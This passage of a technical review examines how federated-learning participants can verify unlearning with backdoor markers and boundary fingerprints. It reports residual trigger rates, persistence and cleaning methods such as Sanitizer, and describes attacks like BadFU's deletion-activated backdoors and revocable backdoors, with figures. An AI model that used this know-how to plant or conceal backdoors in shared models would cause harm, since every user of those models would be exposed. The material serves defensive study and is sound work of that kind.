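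An honest leaver probably doesn't make the model easier to fool, because training on altered pictures with correct labels is a small amount of adversarial training. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of adversarial training by all participants. With data spread evenly among them, an undefended CIFAR-10 model classified fewer than 1% of adversarial examples correctly. Adversarial training raised this to between 78% and 84% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by one point. One leaver with 100 pictures can't be expected to improve robustness nearly as much.

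A dishonest leaver is more worrying because altered data can turn unlearning itself into an attack. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 survey, describes "over-unlearning", in which an attacker submits altered data with an unlearning request to shift the decision boundary. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) reports that such requests can severely reduce a model's accuracy. These attackers alter data so that unlearning it damages the model, while VeriFi's rule only selects inputs near the boundary. The results are a reason for caution whenever a server unlearns data supplied by the leaver, but they don't measure the risk of an honest fingerprint.

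### Whether the examples still work on a later model

A participant that has left no longer receives new versions of the shared model. How long its knowledge remains useful depends on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another.

Ordinary adversarial examples often transfer well between federated models. Li, Gao and Wang (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* that examples fooling one CIFAR-10 model also fooled another 99.8% of the time with a large network and 76% with a small one. Xiong and colleagues list former participants as possible attackers, and find that transfer falls as the attacker's and victim's models diverge. Retraining from a new starting point may not separate the models enough to prevent transfer. Ding and colleagues expect models trained this way on the same data to remain vulnerable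 to each other's adversarial examples.

Transfer was weaker in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Malware with ten changed bytes evaded the detector 90% of the time when the attacker had the exact model, but only 35% when the attacker had a version retrained from a different random start. Attackers who used several substitute models came close to 90%.

Fingerprint inputs should transfer less well than these because they lie so close to one model's boundary. In the IPGuard experiments, independently trained models gave the recorded answer for at most 9% of such points. This figure doesn't quite measure safety, since a model can disagree with the recorded answer and still be wrong. Copies that were trained further gave the recorded answer every time. The leaver's inputs may therefore keep working for a while if the federation only continues training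 after unlearning, but most may stop working after full retraining.

A boundary fingerprint is therefore of little use for an attack. A departing client that wanted to attack the model would do better to keep its last copy and compute stronger adversarial examples that go well past the decision boundary.

### When participants cannot read the model

The comparison changes if the federation hides the model from its participants. Li, Gao and Wang point out that phone keyboards such as Google's Gboard train inside an app, and that a user would have to break into the app or decrypt its messages to obtain the model. Such a user cannot easily compute adversarial examples and cannot plant a boundary fingerprint, because both require the model's gradients.

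Giving leavers access to the model so they can plant fingerprints would create a greater risk than the fingerprints themselves. The operator could instead build the planting and checking into the app, but leavers would then have to trust the operator's software, which defeats much of the purpose of the test.

Hiding the model does not remove the threat entirely. Li, Gao and Wang let attackers train a substitute model on their own data, without seeing the shared model. In a federation of 100, examples from a single participant's substitute transferred 36% of the time. When three participants pooled their data and used a stronger attack, the rate exceeded 80%.

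A leaver who can read the model may not need to plant anything to check unlearning with adversarial examples. Xue and colleagues describe methods that use such examples after unlearning to look for traces of the deleted data, without changing the shared boundary. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) examines whether an unlearned model and a retrained one respond differently to slightly altered versions of deleted samples, even when the two are statistically indistinguishable. It describes this question as largely unexplored.

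### PrivEraserVerify's fingerprints

*PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, Islam and Yeafi, 2026) uses "fingerprint" to mean a pattern in the updates a participant uploads, rather than inputs near a decision boundary. Each participant creates these "gradient fingerprints" by adding small perturbations to its updates during training. After unlearning, the departing participant or its peers query the new model with marked data and calculate an influence score. A score below a threshold $\delta$ counts as proof of removal. The paper gives no formula for the score.

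To unlearn, the server rebuilds the model from saved updates. It discards the leaver's updates and adds random noise to everyone else's, with more noise in the layers it scores as most sensitive. A missing fingerprint is therefore hard to interpret. The fingerprint was in the discarded updates, so it should disappear even if the leaver's data still influences the model through updates that other participants computed from earlier versions of it. The noise could also hide a faint fingerprint without removing it.

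Goswami and colleagues report that the check succeeded on CIFAR-10, handwritten characters and chest X-rays. They give no scores from before unlearning and no control run in which the server ignored the request. Without these, the result does not show that the check can detect a server that failed to unlearn.

Goswami and colleagues call their method non-invasive because it avoids backdoors and, they say, does not interfere with normal training. It would probably count as invasive under Gao and colleagues' definition, since participants deliberately alter their updates. Goswami and colleagues report no tests of the method's security, such as whether an attacker could forge or erase a fingerprint, or use one to harm the shared model. They suggest adding cryptographic guarantees in future work to strengthen trust where some parties may be hostile.

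## Measuring and removing what a backdoor marker leaves behind

A residual backdoor is one whose trigger still works in the shared model after a client has left. Its strength depends on how the server unlearned the client's data and how quickly ordinary training weakens the trigger's effect. The federation has to measure it separately, because the departing client's own test can pass while the trigger still works on a large share of inputs.

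### What remained in VeriFi's experiments

Gao and colleagues measured the trigger success rate at the end of training on the three datasets where they had managed to plant the marker. They compared three subtraction methods with a run in which the participant left and the server did nothing:

| Dataset | Rounds since marking | No unlearning | Calibrated subtraction | Generated subtraction | Individual subtraction |
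|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90 | 58.2% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 30.4% | 30.2% | 30.4% | 30.2% |
| Spoken commands | 40 | 54.6% | 29.8% | 30.4% | 49.4% |

All three datasets have ten classes, so a model that guessed at random would give the chosen label about 10% of the time.

Subtraction made almost no difference on the digits or CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 rate fell from 84.8% just after marking to about 30% whether or not the server unlearned, so the other participants' training must have caused the drop. On spoken commands, two of the methods lowered the rate by about 25 points. The results are probably weak because each round of subtraction removes so little.

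On CIFAR-10, the trigger success rate fell by 54 points even without unlearning, so a leaver who set VeriFi's threshold at 50 points and checked at the end of training would wrongly conclude that the server had unlearned their data. Comparing the rounds just before and just after unlearning avoids most of this error, and the round-by-round figures in *HermesHFL* make that comparison possible.

Full retraining removes the trigger because the new model never trains on the altered examples. Gao and colleagues gave no final rates for retraining from a breakpoint, noise or scaling, but they mapped which parts of one picture, a dog with the white square on it, most affected the model's answer. The square no longer mattered after full retraining, and it still mattered somewhat, though much less than before, after the other three methods. A map of one picture is weak evidence, so a federation that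 uses these methods should measure the rate itself.

Retraining is safe, with one exception. Xue and colleagues describe a verification method in which the trigger stays inactive until the server deletes part of the data. The deleted part had been suppressing the trigger, while the data that teaches the model the trigger stays in the training set, so retraining on what remains would produce a working backdoor. *BadFU* (2025) presents an attack on federated learning that uses unlearning in this way. An honest client that withdraws all its data leaves nothing behind to teach the trigger, but the possibility of such an attack is a reason to run trigger tests both before and after unlearning.

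### Who can use the trigger, and when

The risk is greatest when unlearning fails, because the trigger can then keep working after federated training ends. There is also a risk between marking and unlearning, when the trigger is strongest. That period lasted ten rounds in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and anyone who saves a copy of the model from those rounds has a model with a working backdoor, even if the server later removes it from its own copy.

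The leaver is the obvious person to exploit the remaining backdoor. A 30% success rate understates the danger from them, because they hold a recent copy of the model and can test the trigger on many pictures, then use only those on which it works. An attacker without a copy could make several attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of working, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

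Someone else may learn the trigger from the leaver, guess it if it is as simple as a white square in a corner, or reconstruct it from the model. Reconstruction takes more work, but defenders already have tools for it. Neural Cleanse, a standard defence, searches for a small pattern that pushes pictures of any kind towards one label. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review and experimental study of federated backdoors, ran it on 30 backdoored CIFAR-10 models with only 100 clean pictures. In every case it found a pattern that worked 99% of the time. The pattern need not match the planted trigger, and the planted triggers in these models were much stronger than a 30% residue. Even so, keeping the trigger secret gives little protection once outsiders have the weights.

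### Passing the test with a working trigger

On CIFAR-10, the trigger still fired on 30% of inputs after unlearning. A departing client who ran the ten-query test and accepted the deletion if the trigger fired fewer than five times would accept it about 85% of the time. On handwritten digits, where the trigger still fired on 58% of inputs, the client would accept it about 20% of the time.

The test is sound, but its cut-off is meant to distinguish complete deletion from no deletion. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know how high the backdoor's success rate could still be. If ten queries produce no hits, the true rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With no hits in 300 queries, the upper limit falls to 1%.

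### How long triggers last

A federation might hope to wait until the trigger fades. Lian and colleagues measured how well this works when a single client plants a simple patch trigger without amplification. As in VeriFi, the server drew ten of 100 clients per round. The client took part either at random over 200 rounds or in every round for 20 rounds, which gave about the same number of altered updates. It then left, and honest clients trained for another 100 rounds:

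| Data and type of network | Planted over 200 rounds: rate at departure, then 100 rounds later | Planted over 20 rounds: rate at departure, then 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 87% → 82% | 92% → 80% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 42% → 18% | 63% → 13% |
| Clothing pictures, simple network | 64% → 62% | 77% → 53% |
| Clothing pictures, convolutional | 30% → 19% | 42% → 12% |
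| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 52% → 17% | 74% → 16% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46% → 24% | 67% → 16% |

How much the triggers weakened depended heavily on the type of network. Triggers in the convolutional networks, which are designed for images, lost a third or more of their strength. In the simple networks, most of the response remained after 100 rounds, so waiting for it to fade would have achieved little.

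Concentrated planting also gave a stronger marker and a smaller residue in all six cases, though on ResNet-18 the residue differed by only about a point. This is another reason to let participants plant markers only when they leave, since the trigger is then easier to read during the test and slightly weaker afterwards.

Triggers designed to last, however, can keep working long after the attackers leave. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients planted one over 100 rounds, and it still worked more than 90% of the time over 900 rounds after they stopped. Most of the comparison attacks faded quickly. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a trigger that remained effective for over 1,000 rounds after the attackers left, even though the server ran a defence. In the same experiment, a simple patch trigger similar to VeriFi's gradually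 became less effective.

An honest client leaving the federation has no reason to copy these attacks, but they show that some triggers persist even if the federation keeps training. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of backdoors in federated surveillance systems, likewise finds that honest aggregation alone cannot remove them. It also finds that backdoors do not fade at a steady rate, so it is hard to predict from a few early measurements when a trigger will be gone.

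A backdoor can still work on some inputs after its published lifespan ends. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks, defines lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack for which the backdoor's success rate stays above 50%. By that measure, the lifespan of VeriFi's CIFAR-10 trigger was already over at the end of training, although the trigger still worked on 30% of inputs. Of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 did not report whether the backdoor persisted once only honest clients were training.

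### Markers designed to fade

If a marker has to be a backdoor, its designer can try to make it disappear by itself. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) proposes such a marker for checking that the server included a participant's update in the average, rather than for checking unlearning.

The setting is a federation of institutions, such as banks or hospitals, that pay an outside company to run the server. The company might leave out some updates to save computing costs or to favour one institution over another. Cryptographic proofs can detect this but are slow for large models. Qin and colleagues use a short-lived trigger instead:

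1. *Draw up a secret rota.* Each of the $n$ participants receives a secret number from 0 to $n-1$, which determines the rounds in which it acts as the verifier. There is exactly one verifier per round, and the server does not know which participant it is.
2. *Plant the trigger.* The verifier has its own 2 by 2 pixel patch, with a random position and colour, and its own false label. It works out its ordinary update, then adds the change that would teach the model the trigger, multiplied by 10.
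3. *Read it at once.* When the new shared model arrives, the verifier measures the trigger success rate. At 70% or more it accepts the round. A lower rate suggests that the server left out or altered its update.
4. *Let it fade.* The verifier trains on clean data in the following rounds, as do the others, and this overwrites the trigger.

The amplification is narrower than in model replacement, where the planter multiplies its whole update. Here the verifier sends

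$$\hat{g}_v = g_v + \alpha\, g_{bd}$$

where $g_v$ is its ordinary update, $g_{bd}$ is the part that teaches the trigger and $\alpha$ is 10. The contribution from its real data keeps its normal weight. The verifier also calculates $g_{bd}$ on a copy of the model that has already taken the ordinary step, so that the trigger suits the next shared model instead of the current one.

One verifier per round is enough because the server cannot tell which update it must not drop. If the server leaves out a fraction $\rho$ of the participants in each of $k$ rounds, the chance that it drops a verifier's update at least once is

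$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1-(1-\rho)^k$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the chance of detection is 10% after one round, 65% after ten, and $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or 99.997%, after 100. The formula treats each round as an independent draw, but the rota gives every participant exactly one turn in $n$ rounds. A server that always drops the same participant will therefore reach that participant's turn within one full cycle. Dropping one update once will usually go undetected.

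Qin and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and photographs of house numbers. When the server behaved honestly, the trigger success rate stayed above 70%. When the server dropped the verifier's update, the rate fell to about 10%. On CIFAR-100, the check took about one second per round, compared with 1,934 seconds for a cryptographic method, and required no extra communication.

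After the last round, each institution fine-tunes its own copy of the model on clean data to remove what is left of the triggers, and does not upload the result. This suits institutions that each want a private copy, but the last trigger remains in the server's copy and in the copy of any institution that skips this step.

### Whether anything remains

Qin and colleagues conclude that the final model is free of residual backdoor effects. Their main evidence is that once a participant's local model was training only on clean data, the trigger's success rate in that model never exceeded the 70% threshold. But a trigger that worked 60% of the time would also fall below that threshold. The threshold is far too high for deciding whether a model is safe to release, although it is suitable for deciding whether the server included an update.

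A second experiment supports them better. They tried every participant's trigger on the shared model after each round, and describe the success rates as negligible for every trigger except the current verifier's. They give no figures, so the other triggers might still work several per cent of the time.

Research on other federated backdoors makes their result plausible for the triggers they used, because a tiny patch planted in a single round in a convolutional network should fade fastest. The simple networks in Lian and colleagues' experiments are a reason not to apply the result to other models. Because each institution keeps its trigger secret, the others cannot tell whether that trigger will fade or last.

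Fading also doesn't prevent exposure during training. The scheme requires a trigger that works at least 70% of the time in every round, so each version of the shared model contains a backdoor known to one participant. This exposure lasts throughout training, compared with ten rounds for the single departing participant in VeriFi. An operator could stop the checks some rounds before the end to let the last trigger fade, but the server could then drop updates in those rounds undetected.

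A more basic problem with using a fading marker to verify unlearning is that the trigger will disappear whether or not the server unlearns, so its disappearance alone is not evidence of unlearning. The marker could still work if the server unlearned in the very next round and the leaver knew how fast the trigger faded on its own. The leaver could measure this by planting a trial trigger and recording its decline before planting another for the real test, but this would double the number of rounds with a live backdoor. A trigger that lasts longer makes a better test but leaves a worse residue, and no design avoids that trade-off entirely.

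### Cleaning a model without knowing the trigger

An operator that finds or suspects a residue can try to clean the model instead of retraining it. The simplest method is to fine-tune it on clean data. Lian and colleagues did this with 100 images on CIFAR-10 models in which four clients had planted the same trigger. Accuracy fell by more than five points, but the backdoor barely weakened. On ResNet-18, it worked 87% of the time before fine-tuning and 86% after.

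This shows that, without a measurement, fine-tuning on clean data is no assurance that the backdoor is gone. It does not refute the final fine-tuning step of Qin and colleagues, because their institutions use all their own data and their triggers are weaker to begin with.

Reconstructing the trigger worked better. Lian and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to find a trigger pattern, then trained the model to give the correct labels even when that pattern was present. The real trigger's success rate fell to between 21% and 35%, depending on the network and the trigger's layout, which is still about as high as the rate VeriFi left. Accuracy fell by six to ten points.

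Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, found that the effectiveness of leading backdoor removal methods varied considerably with the type of clean data used. This is a problem in federated learning, where the server has no training data and may have to use public images that differ from the participants' data.

Even a low success rate after cleaning can be misleading. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) cleaned backdoored image models with five methods, all of which brought the rate very low. They then trained the cleaned models for five passes on 1,000 pictures, only a few of which carried the trigger (fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 model with 5% of its training data altered). The backdoor's success rate quickly rose again, averaging about 82% and 85% for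 two of the best cleaning methods. Models that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same pictures.

The cleaning had evidently suppressed the trigger response without removing its underlying cause. This matters to a federation because other people often fine-tune a released model, and a few leftover pictures with the trigger could restore the backdoor. Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoor without changing the model, by adding a calculated perturbation to the input.

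### What a disclosed trigger allows

In the same experiments, Min and colleagues also tested a method they call exact purification. They fine-tuned the model on pictures that carried the real trigger but had their correct labels, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. The backdoor's success rate then stayed low even after the retraining that had revived the backdoor in the other models.

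Min and colleagues consider the method impractical because a defender doesn't normally know an attacker's trigger. An honest leaver, however, can disclose its marker's trigger to the server, which can pass it to the remaining participants. They then add the trigger to some of their own pictures, keep the correct labels and train as usual for a few rounds. The leaver shouldn't do this training itself, because its data would then influence the model again. Min and colleagues worked with centrally trained models, so a federation would need to confirm the result on its own model.

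Disclosing the trigger lets every recipient use it against older copies of the model, so participants should delete versions from the marking period. Even exact purification removes only the trigger. If subtraction left the trigger in place, it may well have left the influence of the leaver's other data too, and the erasure request remains unfulfilled.

### A release check

A federation that has allowed a backdoor marker can use the following check before it releases the model:

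1. *Obtain the trigger and its label.* The leaver should disclose them after it has reached its verdict on the unlearning, and not before, since a server that knew the trigger could remove it and keep the data. A leaver who departs in distrust may not want to help, so the rules should make disclosure a condition of planting.
2. *Take a baseline.* The server sends participants a saved model from before the marking round, and they run the trigger on it. This shows how often an unmarked model gives the chosen label anyway.
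3. *Test after unlearning.* Participants add the trigger to at least 300 pictures that do not belong to the target class. They record how often the model gives the false label and how often it gives the correct one, as in the stricter test of *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*. Both rates should match the model's results on the same pictures without the trigger.
4. *Clean if necessary.* If the false label is still too common, the remaining participants train on triggered pictures with correct labels. Going back to a version from before marking would also remove the trigger, but could restore the leaver's data.
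5. *Try to revive it.* On a separate copy, the server or a participant trains for a few passes on a small set of pictures, some with the trigger and the false label. It does the same with an unmarked model. If the backdoor returns much faster in the released model, the cleaning was superficial.
6. *Repeat on the final version.* Later rounds, fine-tuning and further unlearning requests can all change the result, so steps 3 and 5 should use the exact model that the federation intends to release. If several participants have left markers, each trigger needs its own test.

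Lian and colleagues also recommend reporting ordinary accuracy alongside every trigger success rate, to check that a low rate isn't only the result of damage to the model.

If the leaver refuses to disclose the trigger, the operator can search for it with a tool such as Neural Cleanse, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Full retraining without the leaver is then the safest option, despite the computation it requires.

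## Guarding against hostile backdoors passed off as markers

The release check works only if the departing participant discloses the real trigger, which a hostile participant has no reason to do. The server also cannot tell a hostile backdoor from an honest marker by examining the model, because both are a trigger tied to a chosen label and differ only in how the participant later uses them. For example, a participant could train a traffic-sign model to read any sign with a certain sticker as "ahead only" and call the sticker a marker.

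A rule that permits backdoor markers therefore permits hostile backdoors too. Gao and colleagues' VeriFi protocol makes a hostile backdoor easier to hide because it does not require the leaver to tell the server that it has planted anything.

A federation can use registration to stop participants from passing off a hostile backdoor as a marker. Before planting a marker, the leaver could deposit a sealed record of the trigger and its label with someone other than the server. That person would open the record after the leaver gives its verdict. If anyone finds a trigger that matches no record, its planter cannot claim it was a marker. Registration helps to assign blame, but it does not keep backdoors out, because a hostile participant could still register one trigger and plant another.

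### Ten honest participants and ten hostile ones

Luo and Chow (2024), in *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning*, measured what happens when every participant may plant a backdoor. Their backdoors are markers that let joint owners of a model prove later that they helped train it. These markers have to last, while the marker of a participant who leaves should disappear, but participants can plant and abuse both kinds in the same way.

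The federation had 20 participants, ten of whom were honest and ten of whom wanted to control the model's answers. It trained for 200 rounds, and each participant put its own trigger on 10% of its data. Without any defence, the honest markers worked 96% to 100% of the time and the hostile triggers 95% to 99%, depending on the dataset.

In a second experiment, some pairs of honest participants chose the same trigger with different labels. In one pair, for instance, both participants used a white square in the bottom-right corner, one for class 1 and the other for class 2. A model can give only one answer to the same picture, so at most one of the two markers can work on any given picture. The average success rate of the honest markers fell to between 49% and 68%. The hostile triggers still worked at least 94% of the time, because no other marker used the same trigger with a different label.

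A collision could also mislead a leaver who is checking for unlearning. If another participant plants the same trigger with a different label after the leaver has taken its baseline, the success rate of the leaver's backdoor will drop even though the server has deleted nothing. Random triggers, like the ones users plant in Sommer and colleagues' work, make an accidental collision unlikely.

### How Sanitizer makes triggers harmless

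In Luo and Chow's remedy, Sanitizer, the server makes every trigger useless on real images and lets each work only on an artificial image reserved for its owner. The server does not try to separate honest triggers from hostile ones. Participants train as usual and need not cooperate.

1. *Find the units that respond to the trigger.* When a participant uploads its model, the server copies it and trains the copy in reverse on clean pictures until it can barely classify them. Luo and Chow observed that the units (neurons or groups of neurons) most involved in the backdoor change most during this step. The server selects the top 20% in each layer.
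2. *Copy them into a small network.* For ResNet-18, the small network has about 4% of the original's parameters. It classified only 15% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but responded to the trigger almost every time.
3. *Recover the trigger.* The server searches the small network for the trigger, using the method of Neural Cleanse. It does a little of this search in each round and resumes in the next, so the pattern gradually takes shape.
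4. *Prune.* The server sets the selected units to zero in the participant's full model, then averages the pruned models.
5. *Retrain.* After the last round, the server trains the shared model to ignore the recovered triggers on real pictures and to respond to them on artificial ones. Each participant has its own artificial picture, such as a plain background in a unique colour.
6. *Hand over the key.* The server tells each participant which background is its own. To prove its contribution, the participant puts its trigger on that background and queries the model. The background without the trigger has no effect.

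The search in step 3 solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; L\big(f_s((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\; y_t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

where $f_s$ is the small network, $x$ a clean picture and $y_t$ the label under test. The mask $m$ determines which pixels to replace, $\Delta$ is the pattern that replaces them, and the last term penalises large triggers. The server runs the search for every label and picks the one that stands out.

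The retraining in step 5 combines two aims:

$$\min_{\theta}\; 0.8\,L\big(f(x_{\text{real}}+\Delta;\theta),\; y\big) + 0.2\,L\big(f(x_{\text{artificial}}+\Delta;\theta),\; y_t\big)$$

The first term rewards predicting the correct label $y$ for a real picture with the trigger, and the second rewards predicting the participant's chosen label for its artificial picture.

The table gives success rates without and with Sanitizer. With Sanitizer, the rates for honest markers are measured on the artificial pictures, and the rates for hostile triggers on real ones.

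| Dataset | Honest markers collide? | Honest markers | Hostile triggers | Accuracy with no backdoors | Accuracy with backdoors | Accuracy with backdoors and Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures | No | 100% → 99% | 99% → 14% | 90.0% | 84.1% | 87.2% |
| Clothing pictures | Yes | 49% → 100% | 98% → 11% | 90.0% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 99% → 100% | 97% → 12% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
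| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 62% → 100% | 98% → 11% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 96% → 94% | 95% → 3% | 73.0% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 59% → 96% | 95% → 4% | 73.0% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| TinyImageNet | No | 97% → 100% | 98% → 2% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| TinyImageNet | Yes | 68% → 99% | 95% → 3% | 56.6% | 51.6% | 50.2% |

Accuracy with Sanitizer was three to eight points lower than in a federation with no backdoors. Most of that loss came from the 20 backdoors. Sanitizer changed accuracy by −2.7 to +3.1 points compared with the undefended federation.

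Luo and Chow describe the remaining hostile success rates as close to random guessing. That is fair for the first two datasets, which have ten classes each. But random guessing would succeed only 1% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 0.5% on TinyImageNet, which has 200. The hostile triggers still worked about three to six times as often as guessing would on these two datasets.

The server has to do this work during training. When Luo and Chow cleaned only the finished model, the hostile triggers still worked 98% of the time. They suspect that averaging blurs the individual triggers too much for the server to recover them. Lian and colleagues had more success with finished models, but they needed to find only some pattern that worked, while Sanitizer has to recover each participant's trigger.

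Sanitizer adds a moderate amount of computing time. On CIFAR-10, it took the server about 28 seconds per round, compared with 143 seconds for a full search on every participant's complete model.

### Sanitizer's assumptions

Sanitizer requires a server that everyone trusts, that holds clean data, and that sees each participant's model before averaging. Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual models. The clean data was 5% of the whole dataset, about as much as each of the 20 participants held, whereas a server in federated learning normally has none.

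The protection weakened when participants held different kinds of data. In the most uneven case, hostile triggers worked 18% of the time and accuracy was 77%, ten points lower than with evenly spread data. The uneven data itself may explain some of the drop in accuracy. Even this case was fairly mild, since *BadFU* uses more uneven splits to represent hospitals with different specialities.

Luo and Chow expect participants to plant simple patches because these take the least effort, and do not present Sanitizer as a general defence against backdoors. Two other kinds of trigger, a semi-transparent overlay and a computed pattern, did little better against it, working 13% and 16% of the time. All the tests used image classifiers. An attacker who knows about Sanitizer might put more effort into a trigger.

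The server also has less time to check a marker planted at departure. The search builds up over 200 rounds, but a departing client may upload its marked model only once. The server could instead run the full search on that one model, which should be feasible for an occasional departure.

### A server that knows the trigger

Trusting the server is reasonable when the marker proves ownership, but not when it is meant to prove unlearning, because the server is then the party the leaver wants to check. A server that has recovered the trigger can remove the model's response to it and keep the data, and the leaver will wrongly conclude that the data was deleted. Xue and colleagues describe attacks of this kind, which remove the response a verifier looks for but preserve the memorised data.

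Sanitizer also breaks the link between the marker and the leaver's data. Pruning removes the trigger from the leaver's update, and the response in the final model comes from the server's training on artificial pictures. The server could therefore delete the leaver's contribution and leave the response in place, or remove the response and keep the contribution.

Leaving Sanitizer out does not restore the leaver's independence, because any server that sees individual updates and has some clean pictures could run the same search in secret. Sommer and colleagues found that a malicious server using standard backdoor defences could weaken the triggers, but not enough to defeat their test. But their server trained one model on everyone's data. A federated server receives each participant's model separately, and Luo and Chow recovered triggers from such separate models.

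Secure aggregation would hide the departing participant's trigger from the server, but it would hide hostile triggers too. A federation must therefore choose between letting the server neutralize backdoors and letting participants use markers to check the server's unlearning.

An honest leaver could borrow part of Luo and Chow's idea without the server's help. It would train its local copy to give the false label when the trigger is on an artificial background and the correct label when the trigger is on a real picture. Any residue should then be harmless in ordinary use. Luo and Chow tested only the server's version. In the leaver's version, the trigger may start to work on real pictures if the server deletes the correctly labelled examples but not the falsely labelled ones.

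### Backdoors that a deletion switches on

*BadFU*, an attack published in August 2025, exploits that weakness. A hostile participant trains on data that teaches the model to respond to a trigger and data that suppresses that response, then asks the server to delete only the suppressing data.

The experiments used five participants, one of them hostile, and the altered data made up less than 2% of the total. These are the trigger success rates for a simple patch:

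| Data and type of network | Before deletion | After full retraining | After approximate unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 24% | 97% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-5 | 20% | 92% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 22% | 99% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11% | 91% | 49% |

The approximate method here is FedEraser, which corrects stored updates to estimate how training would have gone without the deleted data. Two other approximate methods also switched the backdoor on, raising its success rate to 60% and 86%.

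Full retraining gave the attacker the best results because it removed the suppressing data completely, so more thorough unlearning is no defence. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within three points of a federation with no attacker, so users would have little reason to suspect an attack.

The backdoor had some effect even beforehand. The test excluded pictures that already belonged to the target class, so an unmarked model should rarely have given the false label, yet the rate was 11% to 24%, and 27% to 40% on CIFAR-100. Anyone who knew the trigger could have noticed this, but the server did not know the trigger.

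The conditions also helped the attacker, which was one of only five participants, took part throughout, and held most of the examples of the target class. According to the paper, the attack would probably be harder among many phones, where each participant trains less often and honest updates counteract the attack more strongly.

Existing defences did poorly. Two forms of robust aggregation lowered the trigger's success rate to 1–7% before deletion, but it rose to 77–96% afterwards. Neural Cleanse failed to flag the target class. It also missed an ordinary, active backdoor in the same kind of federation and wrongly flagged a class in a clean model, so its failure here is more a sign of an unreliable detector than of unusually good concealment.

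An honest participant's deletion request did not activate the backdoor. After such a request, the backdoor's success rate fell from 22% to 10% on CIFAR-10 and from 24% to 14% on handwritten digits.

The attack also matters for federations that clean up after honest leavers. If the leaver's altered examples still influence the model, the correctly labelled trigger pictures from the release check's cleaning step suppress the trigger in the same way as BadFU's suppressing data. If a participant that helped with the cleaning later leaves and has its data deleted, the old trigger could return. The federation should keep a record of disclosed triggers and test them again after every such deletion.

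### The same switch as proof of unlearning

DuplexGuard, a verification scheme that Xue and colleagues describe, works on the same principle as BadFU. The owner pairs the data it wants deleted with a second set that stays in training. If the trigger in the second set starts to work, the owner takes this as proof of deletion.

A trigger that starts working after unlearning is in one respect better evidence than one that stops working. An ordinary marker may be missing because other training overwrote it, unlearning damaged the model, or the model never learned it. None of these is likely to make a model respond to a secret pattern with a chosen label. The signal can still be weak when unlearning is approximate, as the 49% in BadFU's results suggests.

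DuplexGuard's severe drawback is that it leaves a working backdoor in the model when the server does what the owner asked. The owner must also keep some data in training, so the scheme does not suit someone who wants to withdraw everything. The server also cannot tell an honest DuplexGuard request from a BadFU attack. A federation should not allow DuplexGuard in a model that other people will use.

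IndirectVerify, a milder variant that Xue and colleagues describe, links pairs of samples so that deleting one changes the model's output for the other. It should affect particular samples instead of every picture that carries a trigger, but the owner must upload a substantial amount of extra data that the server will not delete.

### Backdoors that a deletion erases

An attacker may also want to use a backdoor and then remove it before anyone investigates. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a revocable backdoor. The attacker designs a trigger that is effective and easy to unlearn, uses it, and then asks the provider to delete some of the altered training data. All the altered pictures keep their correct labels, so a provider that inspects the request sees no mislabelled data.

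They tested it on centrally trained models with two approximate unlearning methods. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training pictures altered, the trigger worked 97% to 98% of the time. After a request to delete just 250 pictures, it worked 0.1% to 25% of the time. On ten classes from ImageNet, the rate fell from 79%–85% to 0%–17%.

The erasure also left traces. Accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped by 3 to 14 points, a large drop for such a small deletion. Ordinary backdoors weakened too. The success rate of one strong existing attack fell from 99% to 46% with one unlearning method and to 18% with the other. The unlearning methods evidently accounted for much of the removal, although the special trigger made the backdoor easier to remove.

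The 250 deleted pictures were only about a tenth of the altered ones. The rest still made up 4.5% of the training set, and in a separate run with only 3% altered, the trigger worked 90% of the time. So full retraining after the request would probably have left the backdoor in place. This also matters to honest participants who leave, because a marker can nearly disappear while most of the data used to create it is still in the training set.

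Song and colleagues did not test a federation, but one that permits backdoor markers would suit this attack well. It lets a participant plant a trigger and request a deletion, and it expects the trigger to vanish afterwards. Both kinds of verification now have a hostile counterpart:

| Design | Purpose | Trigger before deletion | Trigger after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor marker | Verification | Works | Should stop working |
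| Revocable backdoor | Attack | Works 79–98% of the time | Works 0–25% of the time |
| DuplexGuard | Verification | Does not work | Should start working |
| BadFU (digits and CIFAR-10) | Attack | Works 11–24% of the time | Works 49–99% of the time |

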